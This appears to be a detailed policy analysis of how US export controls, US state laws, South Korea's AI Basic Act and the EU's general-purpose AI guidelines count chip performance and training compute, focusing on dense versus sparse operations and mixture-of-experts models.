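Export Compliance Daily quotes BIS as saying that chips below the 2022 limits were still useful for training. The performance density limit makes it harder to avoid a limit on TPP by selling the same silicon as smaller chips. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4. If Nvidia cut the design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below 4,800, but the density would still be 19.4 and paragraph a.2 would cover them all. Nvidia would have to cut it into ten, with a TPP of 1,583 each, to fall outside the entry. The buyer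 would then have to connect ten times as many chips and would lose speed moving data between them.

A manufacturer can also keep a chip outside the entry by lowering its performance density. If it keeps a large die and switches off some of the circuits, the TPP falls but the area stays the same. This works only up to a point, because a data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,400 needs more than 1,500 square millimetres of logic silicon, nearly twice the area of an H100, to stay outside the entry.

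Performance density is calculated from TPP, so it also uses the dense operation count. Counting sparse operations would double both figures for any chip whose sparse peak is twice its dense peak.

### Four chips counted both ways

| Chip | Dense calculation | Dense TPP | Sparse TPP | Threshold | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 × 8 | 4,992 | 9,984 | 4,800 | above on both counts |
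| H100 | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | 31,664 | 4,800 | above on both counts |
| H20 | 296 × 8 | 2,368 | 4,736 | 2,400 | below if dense, above if sparse |
| H200 | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | 31,664 | 21,000 | below if dense, above if sparse |

The H20 is a slower variant of the H100, with a reported dense peak of 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. Its TPP of 2,368 is 1.3% below the 2,400 threshold. With a die of the same area as the H100's, its density would be about 2.9, which is also below the limit of 3.2 in paragraph b.2. The chip therefore falls outside the entry.

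On the sparse count, the H20 would have a TPP of 4,736 and a density of about 5.8, which would put it in paragraph b, just short of the stricter paragraph a. Data-centre chips in paragraph b qualify for a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing, under which the exporter notifies BIS and BIS has 25 days to decide whether to require a licence. Since a correction by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), the notification has had to include the chip's TPP, its performance density and a datasheet or similar document showing how the company markets it. A sparse count would therefore not have banned H20 exports, but it would have given BIS a chance to stop shipments before they began.

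In April 2025 the US government stopped exports of the H20 to China by telling Nvidia that they needed a licence. It required one because of the chip's memory and interconnect bandwidth, which TPP does not measure.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the threshold for the H200 in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Paragraph a covers the H200 whether dense or sparse operations are counted, so an exporter needs a licence to sell it to China. BIS previously presumed that it would refuse the application. Under the 2026 rule, it reviews applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and if the exporter meets conditions on US supply, security and testing.

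The H200's TPP of 15,832 is about 25% below the ceiling. Its sparse figure, 31,664, would be 51% above the ceiling, and BIS would go back to presuming refusal. The rule names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips within the limits, which makes sense only if TPP is a dense figure. *BIS Reverses Course*, a post by the data-centre services company Introl, puts the MI325X's TPP at 20,800, or 1% below the ceiling.

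One condition limits the total TPP that an exporter ships to China to half the total TPP of the same product shipped to US customers. This limit would have the same effect on either count, because doubling every chip's score doubles both totals. The choice of count would matter for a fixed quota, such as the national allocations of TPP that the regulations on CustomsMobile still mention. An allocation of 100 million would cover 6,316 H100s on the dense count but only 3,158 on the sparse one.

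The H20 and H200 cross a threshold in these examples because the metric changes while the thresholds stay fixed. If BIS had chosen the sparse peak in 2022, it would presumably have doubled the thresholds too, and the H20 would have been just below 4,800 instead of just below 2,400. Doubling the thresholds makes the two metrics equivalent for chips whose sparse peak is exactly twice their dense peak, so the choice of metric makes a real difference only between chips with different sparse-to-dense ratios.

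### The case for the dense count

Two versions of Nvidia's Blackwell, the GB200 and the GB300, differ in their ratio of sparse to dense performance. Their dense total processing performance (TPP) scores are 40,000 and 60,000, but both would score 80,000 on a sparse metric. A regulator using the sparse metric would therefore miss an upgrade that speeds up every model able to use 4-bit arithmetic.

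A sparse metric would also penalise chips for a feature that few customers seem to use. Suppose two companies sell data-centre chips with identical multipliers and a dense TPP of 2,000, but only one chip has a 2:4 mode. The sparse metric would score that chip at 4,000 and the other at 2,000. Its maker could disable the 2:4 mode for exports to get back below 2,400, and most buyers would lose nothing. Gaming chips are exempt below 4,800, so one with a dense TPP of 3,000 and a 2:4 mode would score 6,000 and lose its exemption because of a feature that has little to do with games.

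The dense count also fits the formula better, because a chip carries out no more MACs per second in 2:4 mode than in dense mode. A user's calculation on Nvidia's developer forum, *Dense vs Sparse Tensor Core Performance (FP16)*, supports this. If MacTOPS is the number of MACs that a chip can do, it is the same in both modes. The dense rule would then serve mostly to prevent a brochure's figure from replacing the calculated one, which the neighbouring note would otherwise allow.

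The dense rate also suits export control because it has a definite maximum. The sparse rate of a 2:4 mode has one too, but that of a chip that skips zeros in any position does not. Such a chip's dense-equivalent rate doubles when half the weights are zero, rises tenfold when 90% are zero, and keeps rising as the share of zeros grows. To give the chip a sparse TPP, BIS would have to specify what share of zeros to assume.

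For memory bandwidth, BIS counts the bytes that cross the connection, just as it counts the operations that the multipliers carry out. An H200's bandwidth is therefore 4.8 terabytes per second, even with compressed weights. 2:4 compression shrinks 16-bit weights to 36/64 of their size, so the H200 could load them as fast as a chip with 8.5 terabytes per second could load uncompressed ones. The 8.5 figure is well above the 6.5 allowed by the 2026 rule.

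### What the dense count misses

The metric understates the performance of chips that get most of their useful speed from skipping zeros. A data-centre chip with a dense peak of 250 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and a die of 800 square millimetres would have a TPP of 2,000 and a performance density of 2.5, so it would fall outside entry 3A090. If it could skip zeros in any position and ran a model with 90% of its weights at zero, it could at best do the work of an ordinary chip with a TPP of 20,000. That ordinary chip would need a licence for China and would only just qualify for case-by-case review.

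This is less alarming for now because the buyer needs a model that still works well with 90% of its weights removed, and the overhead of skipping those weights would keep the chip below its ideal speed, especially in training. Even the modest 2:4 pattern has had few known users. But if the best chips Chinese developers can buy under export controls are fast only on sparse models, they have a stronger motive than anyone else to make sparse models work, so the lack of demand elsewhere is poor evidence about what they will do.

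The dense rule is also worded slightly too narrowly. It covers chips "that provide processing of both sparse and dense matrices", so a chip that accepted only pruned matrices would fall outside it, and the exporter would have to go back to the theoretical peak and the manufacturer's highest claim. A company might then get a lower score by adding a slow dense mode. If a chip drops zeros automatically and has no separate sparse mode, "without sparsity" has to refer to the data rather than a chip setting. An exporter could reasonably take it to mean the chip's peak on matrices that contain no zeros.

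Regulators could test chips on real models instead of using theoretical peaks. Qualcomm argues that benchmarks and everyday uses ultimately determine what a processor can do, and a benchmark would measure how much skipping operations helps. But the results depend on the software and the choice of model, both of which change after a chip is sold. A manufacturer that wanted to stay below a limit would also have a strong incentive to submit slow software, whereas a theoretical peak, though cruder, is much harder to manipulate.

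BIS's 2026 rule requires an independent US laboratory to confirm that the chips do not exceed the TPP stated in the application. The laboratory may do this by testing a sample from each batch. The rule does not prescribe a test method, so a laboratory could time an H200 on pruned matrices, count the skipped operations, and record a rate above the chip's dense peak. To check the figure that BIS uses, the laboratory would have to run dense matrices or count only the MACs that the chip carried out.

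BIS could make a modest improvement by keeping the dense threshold and also asking for the sparse peak. Applicants under the 2026 rule already have to report TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power, so reporting one more number would take almost no extra work. BIS would then notice if a chip with a low TPP had an unusually high sparse peak, and could investigate before deciding on the licence.

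### How the rule applies to Rubin

Rubin can process both dense and sparse matrices, so under the dense rule its TPP would be based on its dense peak of 35 petaflop/s: 35,000 teraflop/s × 4 bits = 140,000. The compressed figure of 50 petaflop/s would give a TPP of 200,000.

The lower figure is the better reading of the rule, because by the time the attention scores reach the multipliers, Rubin has discarded half of them and is running in sparse mode. An official could still argue that the chip is processing dense matrices at 50 petaflop/s, since the developer supplies an ordinary model and the scores start out as a dense matrix. Nvidia's vaguer labels of January 2026 might have encouraged that reading.

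The answer doesn't matter in practice for Rubin, because its dense TPP of 140,000 is already almost seven times the ceiling for case-by-case review. It could matter for a smaller chip with the same feature, such as a version Nvidia cut down for the Chinese market. If such a chip kept Rubin's 50-to-35 ratio of compressed to dense performance, a dense TPP between 14,700 and 21,000 would put it below the ceiling on the dense count but at or above it on the compressed count.

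## The proposed US reporting rule and the laws set at 10^26 operations

BIS used the words "without sparsity" again in September 2024, when it proposed that AI developers and owners of large computing clusters report to the government every quarter. The proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024), had two triggers: a training run of more than 10^26 operations, with no qualifier about sparsity, and a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second "for AI training, without sparsity".

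BIS never adopted the rule. But California, New York and South Korea have since set legal thresholds at 10^26 operations, so the definition of an operation still matters.

### The two triggers

Under the proposal, a company that crossed either threshold, or planned to within six months, would have had to notify BIS by email. It would then have had 30 days to answer questions about its training plans, its security, who held the model's weights and the model's safety test results. The law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development* (2024), lists the penalties as a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time.

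A note to the paragraph resolved an old ambiguity for both triggers by counting a multiply-accumulate (MAC), "D = A × B + C", as two operations. A run of 6 × 10^25 MACs would therefore have counted as 1.2 × 10^26 operations and been reportable. Under the older convention of one flop per MAC, it would have been below the threshold. The note has no exception for a MAC in which A or B is zero.

The proposal does not explain why only the cluster trigger mentions sparsity. A plausible reason is that the size of a cluster comes from datasheets, which may list two peak rates for the same chip, so BIS had to choose one, whereas a training run has no datasheet. The phrase "without sparsity" could also have had the opposite effect on a training run. It lowers a chip's figure to the rate that the multipliers execute, but officials could have read it as an instruction to count a training run as if the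 developer had used no sparsity, which would raise the figure from the executed count to the dense-equivalent one.

BIS was carrying out Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to define technical conditions for reporting and set interim conditions itself (Federal Register, 2023).

| Condition | Executive Order 14110 | BIS proposal |
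|---|---|---|
| Training run | more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | more than 10^26 computational operations, "e.g., integer or floating-point" |
| Cluster's peak rate | 10^20 per second "for training AI" | above 10^20 per second "for AI training, without sparsity" |
| Network speed | over 100 Gbit/s | over 300 Gbit/s |
| Location | a single data centre | no condition |
| Operations per MAC | not specified | two |

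BIS kept the order's two large numbers but changed the conditions attached to them. Requiring a faster network and excluding sparsity from the count took some clusters out of the rule, while dropping the single-site condition could bring in clusters spread over several buildings. The order also set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and BIS planned to cover those models in a separate survey.

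### How many chips make a reportable cluster

Dividing 10^20 by the H100's peak throughput gives the number of chips at which a cluster reaches the threshold.

| H100 peak used | Teraflop/s per chip | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, dense | 989 | 101,000 |
| 16-bit, sparse | 1,979 | 50,500 |
| 8-bit, dense | 1,979 | 50,500 |
| 8-bit, sparse | 3,958 | 25,300 |

The words "without sparsity" rule out the figure of 25,300. Under the executive order, an official could have used Nvidia's datasheet to argue that a company with 30,000 H100s had to report. Under the proposal, that company would have been well below the threshold.

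The threshold could still be either 50,500 or 101,000 H100s, because the proposal does not specify a number format. "Theoretical maximum" points to the chip's fastest format, and the mention of integer operations suggests that BIS was not thinking only of 16-bit floating-point arithmetic. "For AI training" weighs against counting a format that is useful only for inference, but developers can train in 8-bit floating-point numbers on an H100, so 50,500 is the better reading. A company with 70,000 H100s that trained only in 16 bits could still have argued that it was exempt because its cluster reached 6.9 × 10^19 operations per second, although the same cluster reaches 1.4 × 10^20 at 8 bits.

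On newer chips, the number format matters much more than sparsity. A cluster of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs would need 25,000 chips to reach the threshold at dense 16-bit rates, about 5,700 at 8 bits and about 2,860 at 4 bits. Nvidia labels the dense 4-bit rate as Rubin's training rate, so it is hard to argue that 4-bit arithmetic is only for inference. Using the compressed rate of 50 petaflop/s would lower the count to 2,000. The choice of format can change the chip count almost ninefold, while the choice between the dense and compressed peaks changes it by a factor of 1.4.

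BIS already had a metric, TPP, that largely avoids this problem because an H100 scores the same at 8 bits as at 16. Four months after the reporting proposal, BIS used TPP to limit the total computing power that many countries could import. The limit for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million per country, or about 49,900 H100s. A threshold of 10^20 operations per second at 8 bits would be almost the same, at 800 million TPP. If BIS had written the cluster trigger in TPP, the company with 70,000 H100s could not have disputed whether its cluster met it.

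The two triggers are also consistent with each other. A cluster with a dense peak of 10^20 operations per second, running at 40% utilisation, completes 10^26 operations in 29 days. A cluster that reaches 10^20 only on its doubled sparse peak would take 58 days to complete a dense run of the same size at the same utilisation. Counting sparse peaks would have covered clusters with half the real training capacity that the threshold seems to require.

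### The end of the order and the proposal

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, before BIS had finalised its reporting rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a public database of AI laws, still listed the rule as proposed in November 2024. BIS had relied on the Defense Production Act for its authority to demand the information, but the instruction to demand it and the thresholds came from the order.

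The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a later order, 14409, with some similar tasks. The order creates a category of "covered frontier models" and expands voluntary oversight of them, but does not require licensing or clearance before release.

### Model weights under entry 4E091

The most detailed American definition of a training operation is in another Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) text, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI diffusion rule. The rule added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List. The entry covers the weights of a model "trained utilizing 10^26 or more 'operations'", unless the developer has published them. An exporter would need a licence to send such weights abroad, with an exception for certain companies and countries.

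A technical note defines operations as the mathematical operations in pre-training and any later training, such as fine-tuning, but not in collecting and selecting the data. The exporter should include the operations "required to perform all steps", covering the forward and backward passes through "all relevant layers", "regardless of the implementation and hardware limitations". In BIS's example, a single layer connects every input to every output, and the count is the usual six operations per weight per data point.

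The note does not mention sparsity or experts, and the difficulty does not arise in its example because every weight takes part in every pass. Its wording still helps with three kinds of discrepancy.

1. For an inactive expert, the operations are not "required". The model's own design sends the token elsewhere, whatever chip it runs on. The developer should leave them out.
2. For zeros that a chip skips, the saving depends on the hardware. "Regardless of the implementation" suggests counting the skipped operations, although a developer could reply that a model designed with fixed zeros never required them.
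3. For a forward pass that the developer repeats to save memory, the extra work is again a matter of implementation. The note suggests leaving it out.

The resulting total is closer to the number of operations in the model's mathematical description than to either the executed count or the dense-equivalent count. For example, a run with a textbook count of 9 × 10^25 operations executes 1.2 × 10^26 if the developer recomputes the whole forward pass, but it would probably still fall outside entry 4E091.

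If more than 10% of a model's training operations use unpublished data generated by a single other model, the exporter must also add the operations used to generate that data. If the generating model's weights are also unpublished, the exporter must add the operations used to train it, without counting any operation twice. Suppose a developer uses 3 × 10^25 operations to train a new model and takes half of its data from a closed model trained with 8 × 10^25. The new model's total is at least 1.1 × 10^26, so the entry covers it. If the generating model is a mixture of experts, its part of the total also depends on the counting method.

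A further note exempts closed models that are weaker than the best open model. The exporter estimates how many operations the most efficient published methods would need to match that open model, and any closed model trained with fewer is exempt. A dense-equivalent count could loosen this rule. Suppose the best open model is a mixture of experts, trained as efficiently as published methods allow, with a dense-equivalent count of 1.2 × 10^26 and a much lower executed count. Counting every parameter would exempt closed models trained with between 10^26 and 1.2 × 10^26 operations, while counting only the active parameters would leave the entry's ordinary threshold of 10^26 in place.

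According to GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, the diffusion rule took effect on 13 January 2025 and gave exporters until 15 May to comply with most of it. Kirkland & Ellis (2025), a law firm, reports that the Commerce Department began to rescind the rule on 13 May and told its officials not to enforce it. A year later GAO decided that Commerce's announcement of these steps was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Pillsbury, another law firm, concluded from the decision that the diffusion rule "remains legally in effect". In May 2026, therefore, Commerce was not enforcing entry 4E091 but had not validly removed it, even though the diffusion rule is often described as withdrawn.

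### The state laws and the Korean decree

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained using "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point ...". The wording comes from the now-revoked Executive Order 14110. Developers of such models must publish information about them and report serious safety incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework.

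California's SB 53 counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The BIS proposal defined a "training run" as any process by which a model learns from data. Under that definition, a developer that spent 8 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning might have counted them as two runs, each below the threshold. Under SB 53 the total is 1.2 × 10^26. But SB 53 does not define an operation or address skipped zeros or inactive experts. It also omits the BIS note on MACs, although a court would probably accept two operations per MAC as the industry's convention.

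New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 used the BIS proposal's phrase, "10^26 computational operations (e.g., integer or floating-point operations)". It did not define the phrase or mention sparsity. Amendments in 2026 moved the act's definitions closer to California's.

The 2025 version also required the computing to have cost more than $100 million, which would have settled many disputes over sparsity. At $2 per hour for an H100 running at 40% of its dense 16-bit peak, 10^26 executed operations cost about $140 million. A mixture-of-experts model trained with only 6 × 10^24 executed operations would cost about $8 million, however many parameters it stored. The cost depends on the machine time the developer pays for, so idle experts add little beyond the cost of the memory they occupy. California's definition has no cost test.

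Illinois's SB 315 also uses the figure of 10^26.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, bases safety duties on the cumulative computation used in training and leaves the threshold to a presidential decree. The decree sets it at 10^26 floating-point operations and adds conditions on how advanced and how risky the system is, so the duties do not depend on the count alone. "Cumulative" suggests adding up the stages of training, as in California, but leaves unclear whether to include operations that the hardware skipped. The government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

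### Executed or dense-equivalent

Whether a mixture-of-experts model crosses a threshold can depend on how the rule is read. Suppose a model stores one trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token, and trains on 20 trillion tokens. The executed count is 6 × 50 billion × 20 trillion, or 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below even the EU's threshold of 10^25. The dense-equivalent count, which uses all one trillion parameters, is 1.2 × 10^26, above the American and Korean thresholds.

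The wording of these rules favours counting only the operations executed. Executive Order 14110 and SB 53 refer to a model "trained using" a quantity of computing power, the BIS proposal to a training run "using" operations, and entry 4E091 to a model "trained utilizing" them. A developer does not use computing power on an expert that the router skips. A separate provision of the order, on foreign customers of American cloud companies, covered a model that "requires" more than 10^26 operations. "Requires" leaves slightly more room to consider what a model needs in principle, but a sparse model does not need the skipped operations in principle either.

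The purpose of these thresholds provides a stronger argument for a higher count. BIS said in the diffusion rule that it used compute as a proxy for a model's performance, and cited a consensus that the two rise together "given a fixed model architecture". A mixture of experts has a different architecture from a dense model, and developers choose it because it performs better for the same number of executed operations. Two models with equal executed counts may therefore differ in the capabilities that worry regulators.

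The dense-equivalent count is a poor remedy, though, because it includes operations that were never performed. If the developer in the example doubled the number of experts and kept the active parameters at 50 billion, the count would rise to 2.4 × 10^26 with hardly any additional arithmetic. Nobody would expect the model to be as capable as a two-trillion-parameter dense model trained on the same data. A legislature that wanted to correct for architecture would do better to lower the threshold or add a capability test.

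Zeros in the weights are a harder case for the executed count. If two developers train the same pruned model, one on chips that skip the zeros and the other on chips that multiply them, only the second may cross the threshold. Repeated forward passes have a similar effect. The run with a textbook count of 9 × 10^25 probably falls outside entry 4E091 but exceeds 10^26 on a literal reading of SB 53. The definition in 4E091 treats such developers more equally because it largely ignores how they carry out the calculation, but the executed count matches the ordinary meaning of "using".

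### Who would decide

The developer first decides whether it has to report, because it has the training records. Under the BIS proposal, the agency could then have asked follow-up questions and required corrections within 14 days. For entry 4E091, exporters can ask BIS to classify a model or classify it themselves, using official guidance where it exists.

In California, the attorney general enforces SB 53 by suing for civil penalties, so a judge would hear any dispute over the count. By January 2027 and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must also consider whether to recommend changes to the definition of a frontier model. New York's attorney general can also sue, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. South Korea's science ministry administers the AI Basic Act and can issue more detailed criteria.

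A California judge would probably accept a count based on active parameters, given the statute's wording. It is less clear how the judge would treat a run that exceeds 10^26 only because the developer recomputed intermediate results, or falls below it only because the chips skipped zeros. The legislature could settle both cases with one sentence stating whether to count the operations the hardware executed or those the model's design required. BIS used one sentence to settle how to count multiply-accumulates.

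## The EU guidelines on estimating training compute

An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) sets out an official method for estimating training compute, whereas California, New York and South Korea mostly leave developers to work out how to count 10^26 operations. The annex contains two formulas, a list of work to include or leave out, a 30% margin of error and eight worked examples. It has no rule for mixtures of experts or for zeros in the weights, so developers of sparse models have to infer one.

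The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

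The July 2025 text appears to be current. The European Commission's official download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), gives 18 July 2025 as the publication date and mentions no revision. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to 28 April 2026 in one paragraph and 18 July 2026 in another, but these dates are probably errors because it describes the same criterion as the 2025 text.

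### What goes into the total

Developers need the annex to check their models against two main thresholds. A model that generates language, or makes images or video from text, normally counts as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 operations. Above 10^25, the AI Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. For the lower threshold, the European Commission counts only compute that directly contributed to updating the model's parameters. For the higher threshold, it counts cumulative compute, which it interprets as all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

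The cumulative total includes the forward passes that generate unpublished synthetic training data, even for samples the developer throws away. Sparsity can therefore affect the total before training begins. Suppose a developer generates ten trillion tokens and keeps one trillion, using a mixture of experts that has one trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active. At two operations per active parameter per token, this takes 10^24 operations. Counting every parameter would give 2 × 10^25, twice the systemic-risk threshold.

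Developers may leave out evaluations, failed experiments in generating synthetic data, the training of reward models, and the training of a parent model whose outputs they use to teach a smaller one. They may also leave out "recomputation of activations to save memory". A run that repeats its whole forward pass executes about eight operations per parameter per token, but only six count. California's SB 53 leaves open whether the repeated operations count.

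The exclusion of recomputation also shows that the Commission does not count every operation the hardware executes. Recomputation adds nothing to the finished model. A developer could argue that multiplying by zero adds nothing either, so those operations should also be excluded. The Commission presents its list as examples that may change, which leaves room for this argument, but the annex does not endorse it.

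### Counting from the architecture

Developers may use any estimation method, and the European Commission describes two. In the architecture-based method, developers multiply the number of passes through the model by the number of operations "performed" in each full pass, forward and backward. The word "performed" suggests that operations in a mixture-of-experts model should be counted using its active parameters.

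Whether multiplications by zero weights count toward training compute may depend on the chip. On this reading, training a model with 200 billion weights, half of them zero, on 13 trillion tokens crosses the threshold if the chips multiply the zeros but not if they skip them, even though the finished models could be identical.

The Commission also offers a shortcut for "some dense large language models":

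C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the total number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. In a dense model every parameter is active for every token, so P is the same whether it counts all parameters or only active ones. A developer who applied this dense-model formula to a mixture of experts with 5% of its parameters active would overstate the training compute twentyfold.

An earlier draft avoided this problem. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, published it in April 2025 as *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope*. The draft offered the formula for large transformers in general (the transformer is the standard design for language models) and defined P as the parameters "active per forward pass", so a developer of a mixture-of-experts model could have applied it directly.

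In the final version, the Commission both redefined P and limited the formula to dense models, so it probably does not now want to count inactive experts. But the revision removed the clearest official statement that only active parameters count.

The word "large" is a separate problem because it excludes practically no language models. According to a footnote, a model is large enough for the shortcut if it has significantly more parameters than one twelfth of the number of tokens in its input context, the text it processes at once. For a context of 131,072 tokens, that is about 10,900 parameters, and practically every language model has more.

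The Commission seems to have miscopied the condition from the Kaplan paper on scaling laws, which it cites. Kaplan and colleagues compared the context length with the model's *width*, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token.

1. A standard transformer with k layers of width d has about 12 × k × d² weights. At two operations per weight, a forward pass takes 24 × k × d² operations per token.
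2. Attention also has to compare each token with earlier ones. In a context of n tokens, the average token looks back over about n/2 of them.
3. Each layer has two matrix products of this kind, and each takes about (n/2) × d MACs per token. Together they add 2 × k × n × d operations.
4. Dividing the extra operations by those in step 1 gives n / (12 × d).

The backward pass doubles both parts, so the ratio also holds for training as a whole. Attention adds a third to the count for a small model with a width of 2,048 and a context of 8,192 tokens, but only about 4% for a model eight times as wide with the same context. Developers of small models with long contexts can satisfy the Commission's condition and still substantially underestimate their compute, which matters most near the 10^23 threshold.

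### Counting from the hardware

The hardware-based method uses this formula:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak throughput of one chip and U the average utilisation. If a cluster contains several kinds of chip, H is an average weighted by how many there are of each. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results.

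All operations count equally, regardless of the precision of the numbers, whereas the US export metric weights them by bit length.

Two of the European Commission's eight examples use the hardware formula. In one, an image-generation model was trained for 200,000 GPU-hours on A100s. With an assumed peak of 300 teraflop/s and 50% utilisation, this comes to 1.08 × 10^23 operations, which the Commission rounds to 10^23. If the true utilisation was below about 46%, the model was under the threshold. In the other, a language model was trained for 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s. A peak of 989 teraflop/s and the same assumed utilisation give about 6.5 × 10^23 operations.

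Both peaks are dense 16-bit rates, with the A100's 312 teraflop/s rounded down, but the Commission does not label them as dense. The AI Office did so in its draft, where a footnote to an example said that the A100's peak assumed 16-bit training "with no sparsity". The example estimated the training compute of a language model with 1.1 billion parameters by both methods. The result was 1.98 × 10^22 operations based on the parameters and three trillion training tokens, and 2.1 × 10^22 based on 35,000 GPU-hours on A100s at 56% utilisation.

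The Commission later removed several examples, including the 1.1-billion-parameter model along with its footnote, because non-commercial groups had trained the models only for research. The omission therefore looks more like an editing accident than a decision to allow sparse peaks.

The draft also made H a weighted average if a developer used the same chips with different number formats. The final text omits this and mentions only different kinds of hardware, so a developer that trains partly at 16 bits and partly at 8 bits has to work out which peak to use.

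### Why the peak cancels out

These omissions are harmless if the developer measures utilisation against whichever peak it uses. Let R be the average number of operations that each chip carries out per second. Utilisation is R divided by the peak, so U = R / H. Putting this into the Commission's formula gives:

C = N × L × H × (R / H) = N × L × R

Because the peak cancels out, the developer can use the dense peak, the sparse peak or even an incorrect figure and still get the right total.

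If the utilisation was calculated from a different peak, H′, the formula gives N × L × R × (H / H′), so the estimate is off by a factor of H / H′. For an H100, confusing the dense and sparse peaks doubles or halves the estimate.

Suppose 4,000 H100s train a dense model for 60 days, and each carries out 4 × 10^14 operations per second. Sixty days is 5.184 million seconds, so the true total is 4,000 × 5,184,000 × 4 × 10^14, or about 8.3 × 10^24 operations.

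| Peak in the formula, teraflop/s | Utilisation | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 989 (dense) | 40.4%, against the dense peak | 8.3 × 10^24 |
| 1,979 (sparse) | 20.2%, against the sparse peak | 8.3 × 10^24 |
| 1,979 (sparse) | 40.4%, against the dense peak | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 989 (dense) | 20.2%, against the sparse peak | 4.1 × 10^24 |

The overestimate is an easy mistake. Nvidia's H100 datasheet lists only the sparse rates, while engineers usually quote utilisation against the dense peak. A developer that combined the two would notify the Commission of a model that is below the threshold. An underestimate is more serious for the regulator, because it could hide a run of almost 2 × 10^25 operations.

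Even a developer that uses the dense peak can miscalculate its training compute if it relies on the Commission's assumed utilisation. At 50%, the 4,000 chips would appear to have done 1.03 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold. The Commission's assumption is reasonable for a published model whose developer disclosed only GPU-hours, but a developer near the threshold should use its own records.

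The algebra also applies to number formats. Even without sparsity, multiplying a Rubin GPU's dense 4-bit peak by a utilisation measured against its dense 16-bit peak would overstate the total almost ninefold.

### What "GPU utilisation" measures

The formula works only if U is a share of peak operations. The European Commission describes it as the "average percentage of GPU utilisation", but monitoring software often uses "GPU utilisation" to mean the share of time in which a chip is running any program. A chip can be busy in this sense while most of its multipliers wait for data.

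Engineers also divide operations per second by the peak, but they do not all count the same operations. Some include everything the chip executes, while others include only what the model needs, without recomputation. If the 4,000 H100s were busy 95% of the time and repeated every forward pass to save memory, the three measures would give these totals:

| Measure | Utilisation | Estimated total |
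|---|---|---|
| Time during which the chip is busy | 95% | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| All executed operations, divided by the dense peak | 54% | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Operations the model needs, divided by the dense peak | 40% | 8.3 × 10^24 |

Only the last total is below the threshold, and it is the right one because the guidelines exclude recomputation. A developer could get either of the other two by using the correct dense peak and a figure that its staff call utilisation.

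Erben and colleagues use the more precise "Model FLOP Utilisation", which compares the tokens a system processes per second with the most it could process, given the model and the hardware. They treat it as a separate record from the chips' utilisation logs.

Under this definition, the hardware method is not fully independent of the architecture. To calculate utilisation, a developer typically multiplies the tokens each chip processes per second by 6 × P and divides by the chip's peak operations per second. When the developer then multiplies utilisation by the peak, the number of chips and the training time, the peak cancels and the tokens per second add up to D. The result is again 6 × P × D, so the two methods would agree even if P were wrong.

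The AI Office's check of the 1.1-billion-parameter model may have been partly circular for this reason. The developer had reported 3,456 GPU-hours for 300 billion tokens, or about 24,100 tokens per second on each A100. At 6.6 billion operations per token, that is 53% of the assumed peak. The documentation gave 56%, perhaps because the developer included the extra operations in attention. The small gap between the AI Office's two estimates is therefore weak evidence that six operations per parameter was the right count.

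For a mixture of experts, calculating utilisation from all parameters can give an impossible result. Suppose a model has 200 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active, and each H100 processes 3,333 tokens per second. The active parameters account for 4 × 10^14 operations per second, or 40% of the dense peak. Counting all parameters gives 404%. If the model had only 40 billion parameters, with 20 billion still active, the inflated figure would be 81%, which is well above the usual range for training but which a regulator could not dismiss as impossible.

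### The JRC study's rules for sparse models

The study by Erben and colleagues covers what the annex leaves out. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's research service, published it with a notice that it does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position. The study came from a pool of outside experts who also gave input on the guidelines. It is therefore informed advice, but a developer cannot cite it as the official rule.

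For pruned models, Erben and colleagues' rule of counting only non-zero weights can conflict with the Commission's reference to operations "performed", because some chips multiply the zeros anyway. Their rule gives 7.8 × 10^24 operations for the model with 200 billion weights on any chip. This treats identical models equally, but a developer relying on it would have to persuade the Commission to disregard half the operations in its logs.

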